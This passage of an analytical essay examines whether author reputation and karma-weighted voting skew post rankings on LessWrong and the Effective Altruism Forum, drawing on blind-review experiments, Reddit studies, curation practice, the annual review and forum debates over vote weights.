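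Other experiments mostly had similar results. Tomkins and colleagues describe one by Okike and others, who wrote a fake orthopaedics paper and credited it to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Among the 119 reviewers who completed reports, those who saw the names liked the paper significantly better than those who didn't. But in an older experiment by Rebecca Blank, covering 1,498 submissions to an economics journal, hiding names made no significant difference for authors at the top or bottom institutions, while those in the middle did better with their names showing.

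In the best-known study in this area, Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published psychology papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and institutions. Three were recognised, and reviewers turned down eight of the other nine. The result is weaker than it sounds because they resubmitted no papers under the original names for comparison, and journals that reject most submissions might have rejected many of those too.

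### Well-known commenters on Reddit

Names could matter less on a forum where most users are strangers. In *Talking to the crowd*, Jaech, Zayats and colleagues (2015) concluded from six subreddits that reputation was not a dominating factor in which comments scored highest. They measured reputation with a "k-index", modelled on the h-index for scientists. A user with an index of 20 has written 20 comments with at least 20 points each. They counted how often the participant with the highest index wrote a discussion's top comment.

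The chance column in the table is one divided by the average number of comments, which is roughly a given comment's chance of winning if every comment were equally likely to win.

| Subreddit | Comments per post | Expected by chance | Top comment by top-reputation user |
|---|---|---|---|
| AskScience | 8.8 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Fitness | 16.3 | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Politics | 23.7 | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| WorldNews | 26.1 | 3.8% | 3.1% |
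| AskWomen | 50.5 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| AskMen | 58.3 | 1.7% | 3.9% |

Jaech and colleagues say reputation counted most on AskScience, where expertise is more highly valued. But discussions there are short, and the top user won 9.3% of the time, slightly less than expected by chance. AskMen is the only board where the top user won clearly more often than chance.

These counts rule out an overwhelming advantage, but not a moderate one. In a thread of 50 comments, someone whose name doubled their chance of writing the top comment would still not write it 96% of the time. The counts also don't adjust for timing, and early comments tend to score higher. If experienced users often comment late, that would hide some of the benefit of their reputation.

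A second analysis controlled for timing by comparing ten consecutive comments from the same discussion. Information about the author improved predictions most on AskScience, which supports the researchers' view of that board. This information included moderator-checked labels beside usernames and whether the commenter had started the discussion, so the improvement didn't come from reputation alone. Users with a high index may also simply write better comments.

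Jaech and colleagues think fame matters less on Reddit than on Twitter because almost everyone on Reddit is anonymous. LessWrong's regulars know each other's names and often each other's work, so a weak effect on Reddit is little evidence about the effect on LessWrong.

Reputation can also have effects after voting. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026, *The Wisdom of the Loudest*) audited Reddit Answers, a search tool that uses AI to write answers from Reddit comments. They submitted 10,000 questions three times each and compared the comments the tool used with others in the same threads. Software selected the comments, so the audit doesn't show how voters treat a well-known author.

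Selected comments came from users with roughly twice as much karma as other commenters in the same threads. Even so, karma had no statistically significant overall association with selection. The odds of selection rose by 7% for each standard deviation of karma, with a 95% interval from a 2% fall to a 17% rise. They nearly tripled for each standard deviation of a comment's score relative to others in its thread. Karma seemed to work largely through visibility, since comments by high-karma users tended to have higher scores and better positions. So if an author's name attracts extra votes, the tool can extend that advantage to a new audience even if it ignores the name.

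### When a name is good evidence

The reviewers who favoured Smith may have been reasoning sensibly, because readers can rarely check everything in a text. An alignment post might report an experiment that would take weeks to repeat, or depend on a proof that few people will follow line by line. If an author's earlier claims held up, readers have a reason to expect the new ones to hold up too.

Suppose an author's posts vary around an average quality m, with variance τ². A reader's impression r of one post is its true quality plus an error with variance σ². The reader's best estimate of the post's quality is then

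w × r + (1 − w) × m, where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²).

Someone who can check everything makes no error, so w is 1 and the author's record gets no weight. The harder a post is to judge, the more weight the record should get.

This is good advice for one person deciding what to believe, but it can go wrong when many people vote. Their individual errors tend to cancel out, while the author's record, which they have all added, does not. With enough voters, the average settles at

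w × true quality + (1 − w) × m.

With w = 0.5 on a ten-point scale, a post worth 5 by an author who averages 8 ends up at 6.5, and so does a post worth 8 by an author who averages 5. If everyone had voted only on their own impression, the posts would have averaged 5 and 8.

With only a few voters, adding the record still helps, because their errors haven't had much chance to cancel. The two ways of voting are equally accurate, in terms of average squared error, when the number of voters is

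2 + σ² ÷ τ².

With more voters than that, adding the record makes the result worse. If readers' errors are as large as the variation in the author's work, the limit is three voters. The correlation of 0.38 between reviewers at the web search conference implies that the variance of their errors, σ², was about 1.6 times the variance in quality among the papers. If one author's papers vary about as much as the whole set did, the limit is just under four voters. A LessWrong post with 30 voters is well above that limit.

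The calculation assumes that readers make mistakes independently. When an author reports data that nobody else has seen, all the readers may be wrong in the same way. A thousand votes then contain little more information than one, and the author's record remains useful however many people vote. The record is therefore much better evidence about unpublished experiments than about an argument that readers can check step by step.

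The record also has to be accurate, and karma is a doubtful measure of it. If earlier voters gave an author extra points for being well known, the author's karma includes those points, and a reader who takes it as a sign of quality counts the same reputation twice. Karma also combines votes on every subject an author writes about. Predictions that came true, or results that others reproduced, would be better grounds for trust.

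### Do names help reviewers choose better papers?

Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, tested whether reviewers make better choices when they see authors' names. The experiment took place at Cosyne, a neuroscience conference where reviewers see only a two-page summary of each paper. Names should be especially useful there, since reviewers can check so little. Uchida randomly chose which of the 245 reviewers would see names, then randomly assigned each of the 657 submissions to two reviewers who did and two who didn't, so reviewers couldn't pick papers by author.

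Reviewers who saw names scored papers by students almost a quarter of a standard deviation below other papers. Hiding the names shrank that gap by more than 60%, and the gap between papers from higher- and lower-ranked institutions by about 30%.

Five years later, Uchida checked how often other researchers had cited each paper and whether a journal had published it. Scores from reviewers who hadn't seen the authors' names predicted these outcomes as well as scores from reviewers who had. The papers that each group would have accepted had similar citation counts, and the data rule out an average difference of more than about five citations. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality because researchers may also cite a paper for its author's name. That should have made seeing the names look more useful than it is, but seeing them still didn't improve the predictions.

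In a second experiment, Uchida asked reviewers to predict the submissions' outcomes. Mistaken beliefs about the quality of students' papers explained some of the gap between students and others, but other considerations, especially how good a talk the reviewers expected, explained more. Neither explained the gap between institutions, which may reflect a simple preference for highly ranked ones.

Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, found much the same with 530 submissions to another conference. Reviewers who saw names favoured senior co-authors, but their ratings predicted which papers would be published no better than those of blinded reviewers. An earlier version of the paper concluded that these preferences were not based on well-calibrated beliefs.

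Reviewers who see authors' names may agree with one another more without being more accurate. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes a study in which reviewers' ratings of the same paper varied more when the names were hidden. The researchers also found that hiding names reduced bias in favour of prestigious authors less than they had hoped. Seeing the names may have increased agreement by giving reviewers the same useful information or the same prejudice.

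Student status and institution are crude evidence of quality, though. A LessWrong regular who has read someone's posts for years knows much more about that author than a reviewer learns from a university's name. Reputation could therefore be better evidence on LessWrong than it was at these conferences.

LessWrong could find out with a version of Uchida's design. The site already lets readers hide usernames, so it could turn that setting on for a random group of readers and compare their votes with everyone else's. Comparing pseudonymous posts with posts under real names would be less informative, because a long-used pseudonym like Gwern's has its own reputation. An established author could post from a new account, but the post would then lose both the author's name and their heavier automatic vote.

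## Curated posts, core readings and the annual review

LessWrong moderators curate a few posts each week and email them to subscribers, and every winter users vote on posts that are one to two years old. Because both happen after the first votes, they could correct for luck and herding in early scores, or they could reward authors whose posts had already done well.

### From the front page to the mailing list

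Moderators can curate only front-page posts, and they also decide which posts get front-page status. According to *LessWrong FAQ*, a front-page post should be relevant to the site's main interests, stay useful after current events have passed, and try to explain rather than persuade. A team member said in January 2018 that the last condition exists because people who write to persuade are tempted to exaggerate and present data one-sidedly. Other posts stay on the author's personal blog, which most visitors don't see by default.

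At that time, the team expected to tighten the requirements as the site grew and eventually reserve the front page for people with higher karma. The rules in the FAQ don't mention the author's karma, but authors need 2,000 karma to moderate comments on their own front-page posts, compared with 50 on a personal blog.

Moderators discuss candidates and curate those that seem "especially well-written, insightful, instructive, or otherwise important". One of them then explains the choice in a short comment under the post. The post gets a star and a place at the top of the front page's list of latest posts. More than 30,000 subscribers also receive it by email, and typically more than half of them open the email.

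The podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* releases audio versions of all curated posts and all posts with at least 125 points.

According to the FAQ, moderators curate about three posts a week, but the FAQ was written in 2019 and is partly outdated. The podcast provides a rough check, with 362 episodes between its start in 2022 and around the end of 2024, or 2.4 to 3.6 a week depending on the month it began. Some of those episodes cover popular posts that weren't curated, so moderators probably curated somewhat fewer than three posts a week.

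Even at three posts a week, curation has become much harder to get. That rate would have covered about 10% of the 1,500 posts written in 2018, but only 3% of the 4,826 written in 2024 and less than 2% of the 748 written in November 2025. These totals include posts that never reached the front page, so a front-page post's chances of curation are better, but they have very likely fallen too. One team member, disputing their own earlier claim that LessWrong's great writers were in decline, pointed out that a post in the top 5% is now much less likely to be curated.

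### The reasons moderators give

In curation notices, moderators tend to comment on a post's subject and its explanation. One moderator curated a critique of futarchy, the idea of making decisions with prediction markets, because futarchy was among the first ideas they had learned on the site. There was some debate in the comments, but the moderator was "glad to have this key topic explored critically". The same moderator curated a post about a theorem in control theory whose title claims more than its proof shows, and said that "simple straightforward explanations of notable concepts" were a favourite kind of post.

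Neither notice mentions the author's standing, but this is weak evidence that it played no part. A moderator who chose a post partly for its author would be unlikely to say so, and might not be aware of it. A familiar name may also make a moderator more likely to see a post in the first place.

The team was more open about considering an author's standing when it changed the look of the whole site to promote a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that was still on pre-order. Some users took this as an endorsement of the book's message. A team member replied that 80 to 95% of it was the usual promotion of good writing. But the member also said that much of the motivation was a willingness to promote Yudkowsky's work in particular, because it was reliably very good and because he had founded LessWrong and written most of its core texts. The team would probably do the same for another major contributor,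 such as Scott Alexander.

The first of those reasons is about quality, but the second is about the author and would not have applied to a newcomer with an equally good book. This promotion was much bigger than curation, though, so it is weak evidence of how moderators choose among ordinary posts.

### Rescue or second reward

Curation can bring readers to a good post that voters missed. The FAQ doesn't require a minimum score, so a moderator who finds a careful post with 15 points can show it to more people than any early vote could. If 400 people had already opened the post, another 15,000 would be about 38 times its earlier readership. For a post that 5,000 people had already opened, the same gain would be only three times its earlier readership. Curation therefore increases readership proportionally far more for an overlooked post than for a popular one, assuming that people who open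 the email go on to read the post.

But moderators find posts in much the same places as everyone else. If they mostly read posts near the top of the front page, they will choose among those that early votes have kept there, and curation will add to the effect of those votes. An 8-point head start would then improve an established author's chances of being curated as well as being seen on the front page.

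Comparing posts' scores just before curation would show which happens more often. Readers can't easily do this, because a post shows its current score, which includes any votes that curation brought in. LessWrong's staff could work out the earlier scores from the dates of the votes.

The extra votes are probably few compared with the extra readers. If one in twenty people who opened the email voted and each added 1.5 points on average, curation would raise a score by more than 1,100 points, far more than the 125 that counts as popular on the site's own podcast. Scores therefore understate how much attention curated posts get. Being known to thousands of subscribers may be worth more to an author than the karma.

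The best available evidence on who gets curated is a chart of the years in which curated authors joined LessWrong. It was published by the team member who wrote about the decline of the site's great writers and then rebutted the idea. The year an author joined roughly indicates how established they were, but an old account can belong to someone who has hardly posted. Interpreting the chart also requires the same figures for everyone who wrote a front-page post, because long-standing members may write a large share of those. Anyone could make this comparison, since LessWrong's archive can be filtered to show only curated or only front-page posts.

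### Core readings

Curated posts give way to newer ones after a few days. LessWrong also has a permanent collection of core readings, all written by either Yudkowsky or Scott Alexander. Yudkowsky wrote *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a book edited from the essays he posted almost daily from 2006, and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction. The third work, *The Codex*, collects essays by Alexander.

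The home page shows these works only to visitors who aren't logged in, so they are among the first things a newcomer sees. This is the site's clearest case of established authors getting lasting attention. The site's operators chose the works as its foundations, so the attention doesn't result from early votes or vote weights.

The collection may affect newer writers more by setting a standard than by taking attention from their posts. The FAQ says that even members who disagree with the core readings commonly assume others know them, and it warns newcomers that they may get downvotes for ignoring expected knowledge. An outsider who knows a subject well but uses different terms could lose karma. But shared background saves regulars from explaining the same ideas in every post, and nobody needs karma to read the books.

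Curated sequences come below the core readings. They are ordered sets of posts that moderators think belong in the site's canon. Any member can create a sequence, but it goes in a separate community section.

### The annual review

LessWrong describes its annual review as something like peer review for the site, held once "initial hype fades" and flaws have had time to surface. RobertM, a member of the team, made the case for it in December 2025 in *Are we full of bullshit?*, which opened the review of posts from 2024. Few claims on LessWrong can be checked as directly as a mathematical proof or a result in physics, so RobertM argued that the community needs some way to revisit posts that once excited it. He also called himself one of the team's more sceptical members about whether the review is worth the time.

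The review has three stages:

1. For two weeks, voters nominate posts by casting preliminary votes. A post needs two positive votes to continue.
2. For about a month, users write reviews of the nominated posts. A post needs at least one review to continue.
3. For two weeks, voters make their final choices.

Anyone can write a review, but only people with older accounts can vote. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* (Raemon, 2024) set the cut-off at the start of the year under review, so someone who joined in March 2023 and published a post that summer could win but couldn't vote.

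Voters can rate a post 1 if it was good, 4 if it was quite important and 9 if it was a crucial piece of intellectual progress. A vote of strength n costs

1 + 2 + … + n = n × (n + 1) ÷ 2 points,

so the three votes cost 1, 10 and 45 points. Each voter has 500 points, and the software scales down the votes of anyone who spends more. The rising cost discourages people from giving every favourite the maximum.

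It also gives more influence to people who have read more. A voter who gives six posts a 9 spends 270 points for a total vote strength of 54, while one who gives fifty posts a 4 spends all 500 points for a total of 200. A commenter on the 2025 launch post objected to this, expecting only very active users to spend their whole budget.

The annual review also weights votes by the voter's karma. Until the review of 2022's posts, votes by users with at least 1,000 karma counted three times as much as other users' votes. Raemon disliked the sudden jump and wanted to give more weight to people who had shown good judgement for longer, but also considered karma a messy indicator. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* explains the new system, which multiplies each person's votes by the weight of their strong vote.

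| Voter's karma | Old multiplier | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 13 |

The new scale reduces the differences in weight among moderately active users. Someone with 10,000 karma used to count three times as much as someone with 500, and now counts 1.8 times as much. But the highest weight on the scale, which used to be 3 times the lowest, is now 13 times the lowest. Most long-term users have a multiplier of 8 or 9, and a few reach 14.

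Most everyday votes are normal votes, and karma can at most double their weight. In the review, every vote has the weight of a strong vote. If the voter with six favourites has 100 karma and the one with fifty has 10,000, their totals are 162 and 1,800, so the second has about eleven times as much influence on the results.

Few people are involved. Ben Pace of the LessWrong team gave the figures for the first review in *2018 Review* (2020), and RobertM gave the latest figures in *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026).

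| | Posts from 2018 | Posts from 2023 | Posts from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written that year | 1,500 | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | not given | 662 | 671 |
| Judged in the final vote | 75 | 209 | 196 |
| People who wrote reviews | 39 | 100 | 94 |
| People who voted | 59 | 408 | 363 |

In the latest annual review, only 135 voters cast the six or more votes that the team had asked for. A few dozen people with high karma who cast many votes could therefore decide much of the ranking.

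### What winners receive

The top 50 posts, about one in a hundred, win. Moderators treat the vote as a strong indication of what to include but reserve some right to overrule it. The first three reviews led to printed books. The editors largely went down the results until they ran out of space, skipping posts that didn't suit the format.

Since February 2024, winners have had a permanent page instead. *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages* (kave, 2024) describes how the page sorts them into six "books", including one on AI strategy and one on technical AI safety. Winning posts also get their own artwork, and LessWrong features them at the top of its home page and the Alignment Forum's. Cash prizes went to the reviewers, at least in the review of 2022 posts, for which Pace's *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024) lists 31 prizes of $50 to $200, totalling $2,900.

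This gives winners more lasting exposure than curation does, but it also gives their critics some exposure. A review with at least 10 points now appears beside the winning post wherever the site features it. One of the leading posts from 2023 argued for AI control, or limiting the harm AI systems could do even if they tried to get around their safeguards. People who find it on the page of winners also see John Wentworth's case against that research.

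### How much a year's delay corrects

A year's delay removes some of the effects of early votes. By then the ranking formula has pushed the post off the front page, and voters can ask whether they ever used the idea. Raemon encourages reviewers to give evidence of use that early upvotes can't directly provide, such as how many people they sent the post to and what it helped them understand.

The effect of exposure is harder to undo, because people seldom nominate posts they haven't read. The nominations page lists for voters the posts they read, voted on or commented on at the time. The review also adds votes up, as ordinary scores do. If 20% of the 363 voters had read one post and 2% another, about 73 people could support the first and 7 the second. With the same average rating, the first would get ten times as many points.

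The stronger ratings partly make up for this. If seven readers each give a post a 9, it gets 63 points before the karma multiplier. The other post gets about 36 if half of its 73 readers give it a 1 and the rest give it nothing. So a little-read post can win if the few people who know it think it is crucial, which one-click voting wouldn't allow.

Herding can return during the review itself. To discourage strategic voting, the team doesn't update the preliminary results continuously. But partway through the latest review, it published the current top 50, with authors' names, in *Deeper Reviews for the Top 15 of the 2024 Review*. It did this to attract more criticism of the leading posts, which it thought hadn't been evaluated thoroughly enough. Publishing the list also let everyone see who was ahead before the final vote.

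Reviewing a post also moves it up the list of posts to vote on and returns it to the front page. One user pointed out that this discourages criticism. A post needs at least one review to reach the final vote, so a critic who writes the first one may help it win. The user suggested that critical reviews shouldn't count towards this requirement, because critics would otherwise have to wait for someone else to praise the post first.

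Reviews don't seem to change many votes. RobertM wrote that few reviews had influenced his vote, though at least one by Zack Davis had. Davis's reviews drew the most disagreement. In the first annual review, however, several reviews substantially changed Pace's mind.

Another commenter on the launch post wanted an "anti-review" to find posts that were once popular but turned out to be false or confused. Someone replied that the site already has the information needed to do this, by comparing the highest-scoring posts with the results of the review. This would be a useful test of early herding. A popular post that does badly in the review has probably lost some of its appeal, but a large readership may partly explain why a post does well in both.

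### Who wins

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, took first place among the posts of 2024 and had six of the top 50. On average, about one post in a hundred reached the top 50, so at that rate he would have needed to write nearly 580 posts that year to expect six there.

One entry in the interim top 50 has no identifiable author. The other 49 posts have 36 different first authors, six of whom wrote 19 of the posts: Carlsmith wrote five, Ryan Greenblatt four, Sarah Constantin and Jan Kulveit three each, and Wentworth and Buck Shlegeris two each.

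At least 15 of these 36 authors were already established, in the sense that they had also written or co-written one of the 50 winning posts from 2023. They account for 24 of the 49 posts, or 49%, and include Yudkowsky, Greenblatt, Carlsmith and Raemon, who has run several of the reviews.

Their share of all posts was much smaller. If these 15 people had each averaged a post a week, a generous assumption, they would have written 780 posts in 2024, or 16% of the total. They would still have done three times as well as their output would predict.

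The count understates how many winners were established, because it includes only those who also had a winning post the year before. The other 21 authors include long-standing members such as Anna Salamon and Abram Demski. The comparison with all posts may overstate the advantage, because many of those posts were never candidates for the front page. The final top 50 differed somewhat from the interim one, in which Carlsmith was second and had five posts.

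None of this shows favouritism by itself, since good writers should keep winning even if voters are fair. Past winners may also have had more readers in 2024, and so more people who could nominate them. The count shows that the review doesn't mostly discover unknown writers, but it doesn't show whether favouritism, quality or readership explains this.

Hiding authors' names would help, since names sway even expert reviewers. For the first review, the team hid authors on the voting page and listed the posts in random order. It later prioritised helping people sort through the information. In 2024 Raemon asked whether to hide the names again, but doubted that it would achieve much because voters recognise the author once they start reading. That is probably true of regular readers and famous authors. It is less true of voters skimming several hundred titles to decide which posts to open, and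 a familiar name could help a post most at that stage.

The effect of the karma multiplier would be easier to measure. For the last two reviews, the team has published the strength of each vote before the multiplier is applied, to make voters harder to identify. Anyone could add up those figures to see which posts would have won if every voter had counted equally.

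## The Effective Altruism Forum's dispute over unequal votes

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Its main discussion site, the Effective Altruism Forum, adopted LessWrong's software in 2018, including the table that sets a vote's weight by the voter's karma. The forum's users have argued about that table ever since, and most of their arguments also apply to LessWrong.

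The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the forum, planned to change LessWrong's code as little as possible. In the *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement* (2018), its team acknowledged that the new karma system would be more "elitist". They thought proven contributors should have more say than people with new accounts, and hoped that the variety of views among high-karma users would prevent "a tyranny of a few users".

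The largest vote weights are smaller on the Effective Altruism Forum than on LessWrong. In 2018, no forum user had a strong vote worth more than 8 points, and by 2025 some had strong votes worth 9. Yudkowsky's strong vote on LessWrong was reportedly worth 13.

### From the 2018 launch to the 2025 poll

One early critic asked what a top weight of 16 would achieve that a top weight of 2 or 4 would not. The critic also expected any imbalance between viewpoints to grow, because the largest group would upvote its own members and so gain more voting weight.

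A CEA team member replied with a simple model in which each level of the table has half as many users as the level below. The average strong vote is then worth

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + … = 2 points.

If people with heavier votes also vote proportionally more often, the average rises to 3. The team member concluded that the weights would make little difference.

The average doesn't show how much influence the heaviest voters have, though. In the second version of the model, users with at least 500 karma are 6% of the forum and cast 19% of the votes. They supply 40% of the points under the forum's weights, compared with 19% under equal weights, although the model assumes that every vote is a strong one.

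In May 2022 the user Arepo reopened the question in *Revisiting the karma system*. Arepo had written fewer than a dozen posts but already had a strong vote worth 5 points. Upvotes on the complaint then took Arepo past 1,000 karma, which raised the strong vote to 6 points and doubled the normal vote.

Another user posted a proposal to remove strong votes or halve their strength. She argued that people differ in how forcefully they express the same opinion, so strong votes give more influence to those who are less hesitant. She had also co-written a post that started with 8 or 9 points because the software cast a strong vote on behalf of each author.

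In *Possible changes to EA, a big upvoted list*, Young (2023) invited users to vote on reforms to the effective altruism movement. A proposal for equal votes scored 12 points, one for a weekly limit on strong votes scored 21, and one to let readers choose how the site calculates scores got 51. The user titotal pointed out that it is awkward to judge a voting system by votes cast under that system.

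Howard (2025), in *Poll*, avoided some of that problem by asking people to mark on a scale how much they agreed that vote power should rise with karma. More than 60 people seem to have taken part, but no overall result seems to have been published. Most of those who explained their answers supported some scaling, though at least three of them wanted a smaller gap between voters or a cap on vote power.

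The poll probably understated opposition. Bob Jacobs, one of the strongest opponents, noted that people who dislike the karma system tend to leave the forum, as Jacobs largely had.

### Do the weights reward shared views?

Arepo's main argument was that unequal votes worsen groupthink. The most active users earn the most karma, and they also tend to be the most committed to the movement. Committed members are more likely to hold its common beliefs, so posts that express those beliefs would get extra attention even if all votes were equal. Giving these members heavier votes adds to that advantage.

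Each step is plausible, but examples were hard to find. When the user Charles He asked for some, Arepo mentioned the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Arepo thought many forum users wrongly took this thesis to show that AI would very probably kill everyone. Even if many users do make this mistake, that doesn't show that vote weights helped to spread it.

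Arepo also argued that if there is any chance of groupthink, weighted votes can be expected to make it worse, so people should compare that harm with the benefits. That is reasonable, but a very small harm would hardly justify changing the voting system.

Defenders replied that high-karma users disagree with one another. Rían O'M pointed out in 2025 that the user with the second-most karma was Habryka, the head of Lightcone and a prominent critic of CEA. The commenter also suggested testing whether the highest-scoring posts match the views of the highest-karma users, which would be more informative than citing a few well-known names.

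Another defender, abrahamrowe, thought that if the weights entrenched existing opinion, evidence of this should have appeared by 2025. He still saw controversial posts change people's minds. But he saw only the posts that got enough votes to reach him, so his experience is weaker evidence about the posts that didn't.

Robi Rahman argued that scaling votes by karma makes it harder for posts to change the movement's direction. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that a post changes minds by being persuasive and widely read, and that a high score only helps it to be widely read. Equal votes would therefore help only if there were good posts with low scores that would have done better under equal voting. Nanda doubted that there were many such posts, but nobody in the discussion had counted them.

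### Feedback between karma and votes

Knight Lee illustrated how a majority could benefit from karma-weighted voting. Suppose 67 people always upvote one another and 33 others do the same among themselves. With equal votes, the larger group's comments score about twice as high as the smaller group's. If vote weight were proportional to karma, that ratio would grow to four, then eight, then sixteen, as the larger group's extra karma made its votes heavier.

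Lee acknowledged that the forum's actual scale prevents this. Having twice as much karma adds only about one point to a strong vote, so if the smaller group has votes worth 6 points, the larger group's votes are worth 7. Its comments then score about 2.4 times as much:

(67 × 7) ÷ (33 × 6) ≈ 2.4.

The weights do favour the majority, but the gap hardly grows after that.

Lee proposed basing a person's vote weight on how many different people had upvoted them, minus the number who had downvoted them. This would stop heavy votes from producing more heavy votes, but members of the larger group would still have heavier votes because more people would upvote them.

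Charles He suggested discounting repeated upvotes from the same people. Two users who upvote each other throughout a 15-comment exchange can earn a lot of karma even if no one else reads the exchange. But the discount would also reduce the influence of someone with a small, loyal readership, and another user worried that it would make minority interests less visible.

Jacobs was more concerned about retaliation. He said that after he argued against "HBD", a label for claims about innate racial differences, people downvoted his older writing and his voting power fell. Under weighted voting, a downvote can both hide a comment and reduce its author's future voting power.

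How much influence it removes depends on how close the opponent is to a threshold. Six downvotes of 9 points would take someone with 1,050 karma below 1,000, and their normal and strong votes would each lose one point. Someone with 1,700 karma would fall below 1,000 only after 78 such downvotes. Forum rules prohibit mass downvoting of one person's work, and moderators can inspect votes if they suspect it. Jacobs replied that a few hostile votes would go unnoticed, which is probably true, but a few votes would rarely reduce anyone's voting power by much.

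### Quantity and judgement

The case for giving high-karma users stronger votes depends partly on their being better judges. Stefan Schubert wanted even larger differences in voting power because he found the opinions of the best-informed users more useful. Arepo objected that the forum covers many specialised subjects, and that someone who earns karma in one may know little about another. Schubert replied that many posts are general and that experienced users probably avoid voting on subjects they don't understand.

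Schubert did agree that the system rewards quantity too much. MichaelStJules, a prolific commenter, attributed their own high karma ranking mainly to having written many comments that received one or two normal upvotes. They proposed basing the weight of strong votes partly on average karma per vote, which wouldn't penalise people for writing comments that nobody voted on.

If one person receives 500 upvotes of 2 points each and another receives 200 votes totalling 600 points, the first has more karma, 1,000 against 600. The average points per vote would favour the second person, 3 against 2, because their readers seem more enthusiastic.

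But the average also depends on who those readers are, since normal upvotes from users with over 1,000 karma count double. A writer popular with established users would therefore get a heavier vote than one equally popular with newcomers. Charles He also expected people to start writing to get strong reactions, and MichaelStJules agreed that the formula might encourage them to preach to a few enthusiastic supporters.

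In 2025 Austin compared scaling votes by karma to a market, where people with a good record gain influence. Unlike traders, who lose money on bad bets, forum users lose no karma for casting bad votes, which weakens the comparison. Michael Dickens thought experienced users were too ready to upvote shallow posts and drama, but acknowledged that the typical user might be worse.

### When heavy downvotes hide a comment

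The forum collapses a comment when its score reaches −5 and keeps posts with negative scores off the front page. In 2022 MichaelStJules objected that one high-karma user could hide a new post anonymously. Habryka replied that many active voters use the page that lists all posts, and that on LessWrong a negative score tends to attract more attention than a low positive one. His reply does not cover the case where a heavy downvote reduces a post's score from good to barely positive, so that the post loses prominence without looking controversial.

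Two users asked how often this happens. MichaelStJules remembered strong downvotes on a few comments about preventing suffering, but had no data on posts. When someone proposed disabling strong downvotes for a post's first 24 hours, another user asked for evidence that this would do more good than harm.

The most detailed proposal came from Jason, a forum user with a 9-point strong vote, in the comments on Howard's poll. When deciding how to display a post or comment, the forum would count at most a third of the votes on each side as strong and the rest as normal. Suppose three people cast downvotes of 9, 8 and 7 points, for a total of 24. Only one can count as strong, so the downvotes become 9, 2 and 2, and the total falls to 13.

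| Votes on the comment | Current score | Score under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Downvotes of 9, 8 and 7; nine upvotes of 2 | −6 | +5 |
| Five downvotes of 6; four upvotes of 6 | −6 | −2 |

In the first case, three people can currently hide a comment that nine others liked. In the second, opinion is almost evenly split, and the cap raises the comment's score above −5 but leaves it negative. Jason therefore also wanted to require a clear majority of downvotes before the forum hides anything. Four downvotes to three upvotes wouldn't be enough, but 40 to 30 would.

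If the software rounded a third of the votes down to a whole number, a lone strong downvote would count as only 2 points, so no single user could hide a newcomer's comment. The cap would also remove most of an established author's head start on a new post, which might matter more than the cases Jason had in mind. The author's automatic 9-point vote would count as 2 until two other people had upvoted the post.

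The disadvantage is that experienced users could no longer hide spam with one strong downvote. If the cap applied only to display, authors would also earn the same karma as before, so future vote weights would still depend on the uncapped votes.

### Brigading and moderation

Supporters of scaling also value it as protection against fake accounts and brigading, in which people recruit others to vote on something. Howard, who opposed scaling, was partly persuaded by the point about fake accounts.

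This protection depends on who the recruits are. Twenty new accounts can add only 20 points to a post, even with strong votes. Twenty employees of an effective altruism organisation, each with 1,000 karma, can add 40 points with normal votes or 120 with strong ones. The forum's moderators have warned users about asking colleagues to upvote their organisation's posts, and scaling votes by karma makes that kind of brigading more powerful.

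Nick Laing suggested capping votes at 4 or 5 points because a couple of heavy downvotes could bury reasonable comments in discussions of animal welfare. Dickens preferred to let vote weights rise until 1,000 karma and then stop. Either change would keep most of the protection against new accounts. Three users with 9-point strong votes can cancel 20 downvotes from new accounts, and four could do it if the maximum were 5.

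Toby Tremlett argued more broadly that scaled votes keep the forum's moderation sustainable because users push bad posts out of sight. He agreed with most of the cases he saw. But titotal estimated that the forum had only about 10 posts and 30 comments a day, while volunteers moderated a Reddit board about Excel that was three times as active. Jason replied that an Excel board doesn't face sudden controversies like the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded much of the movement.

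Jason also asked whether steeply scaled votes moderated the forum better than mildly scaled ones would, and nobody produced a comparison. Downvotes clearly spare the moderators some work, but that doesn't show that a few people's downvotes need to count for so much more than other people's.

### How often people use strong votes

Jason was less worried about the weight table than about how freely people use strong votes. Someone with a 9-point strong vote who uses it for one vote in twenty adds an average of 2.35 points per vote, while a user with only 100 karma who always votes strongly adds 3.

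A limit on strong votes would address this directly. The CEA team member who defended the weights in 2018 called such a limit a simple remedy for abuse, and users proposed monthly and weekly versions in 2022 and 2023. Suppose two people each vote 50 times a week. One has a 9-point strong vote and always uses it, while the other has 10 karma and casts only normal votes. The first adds 450 points and the second adds 50, a ratio of 9 to 1. If strong votes were limited to five a week, and each person cast five strong votes and 45 normal ones, they would add 135 and 55 points, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1.

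When someone proposed the weekly limit from Young's list, one user admitted they had never noticed the guideline that strong votes are for exceptional cases. Jason asked the forum to publish the share of votes that are strong so that people could compare their habits with everyone else's. I think this would be an easy first step, since some people evidently don't know that their habits are unusual.

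### Letting readers choose the weights

Jason's most popular proposal in 2023 was to let each reader choose the formula for ranking posts, with options for equal votes, the current weights, or random order. He later argued that if one formula was best at finding good posts, readers would gradually move to it. The forum could then learn from their choices instead of choosing a formula in advance.

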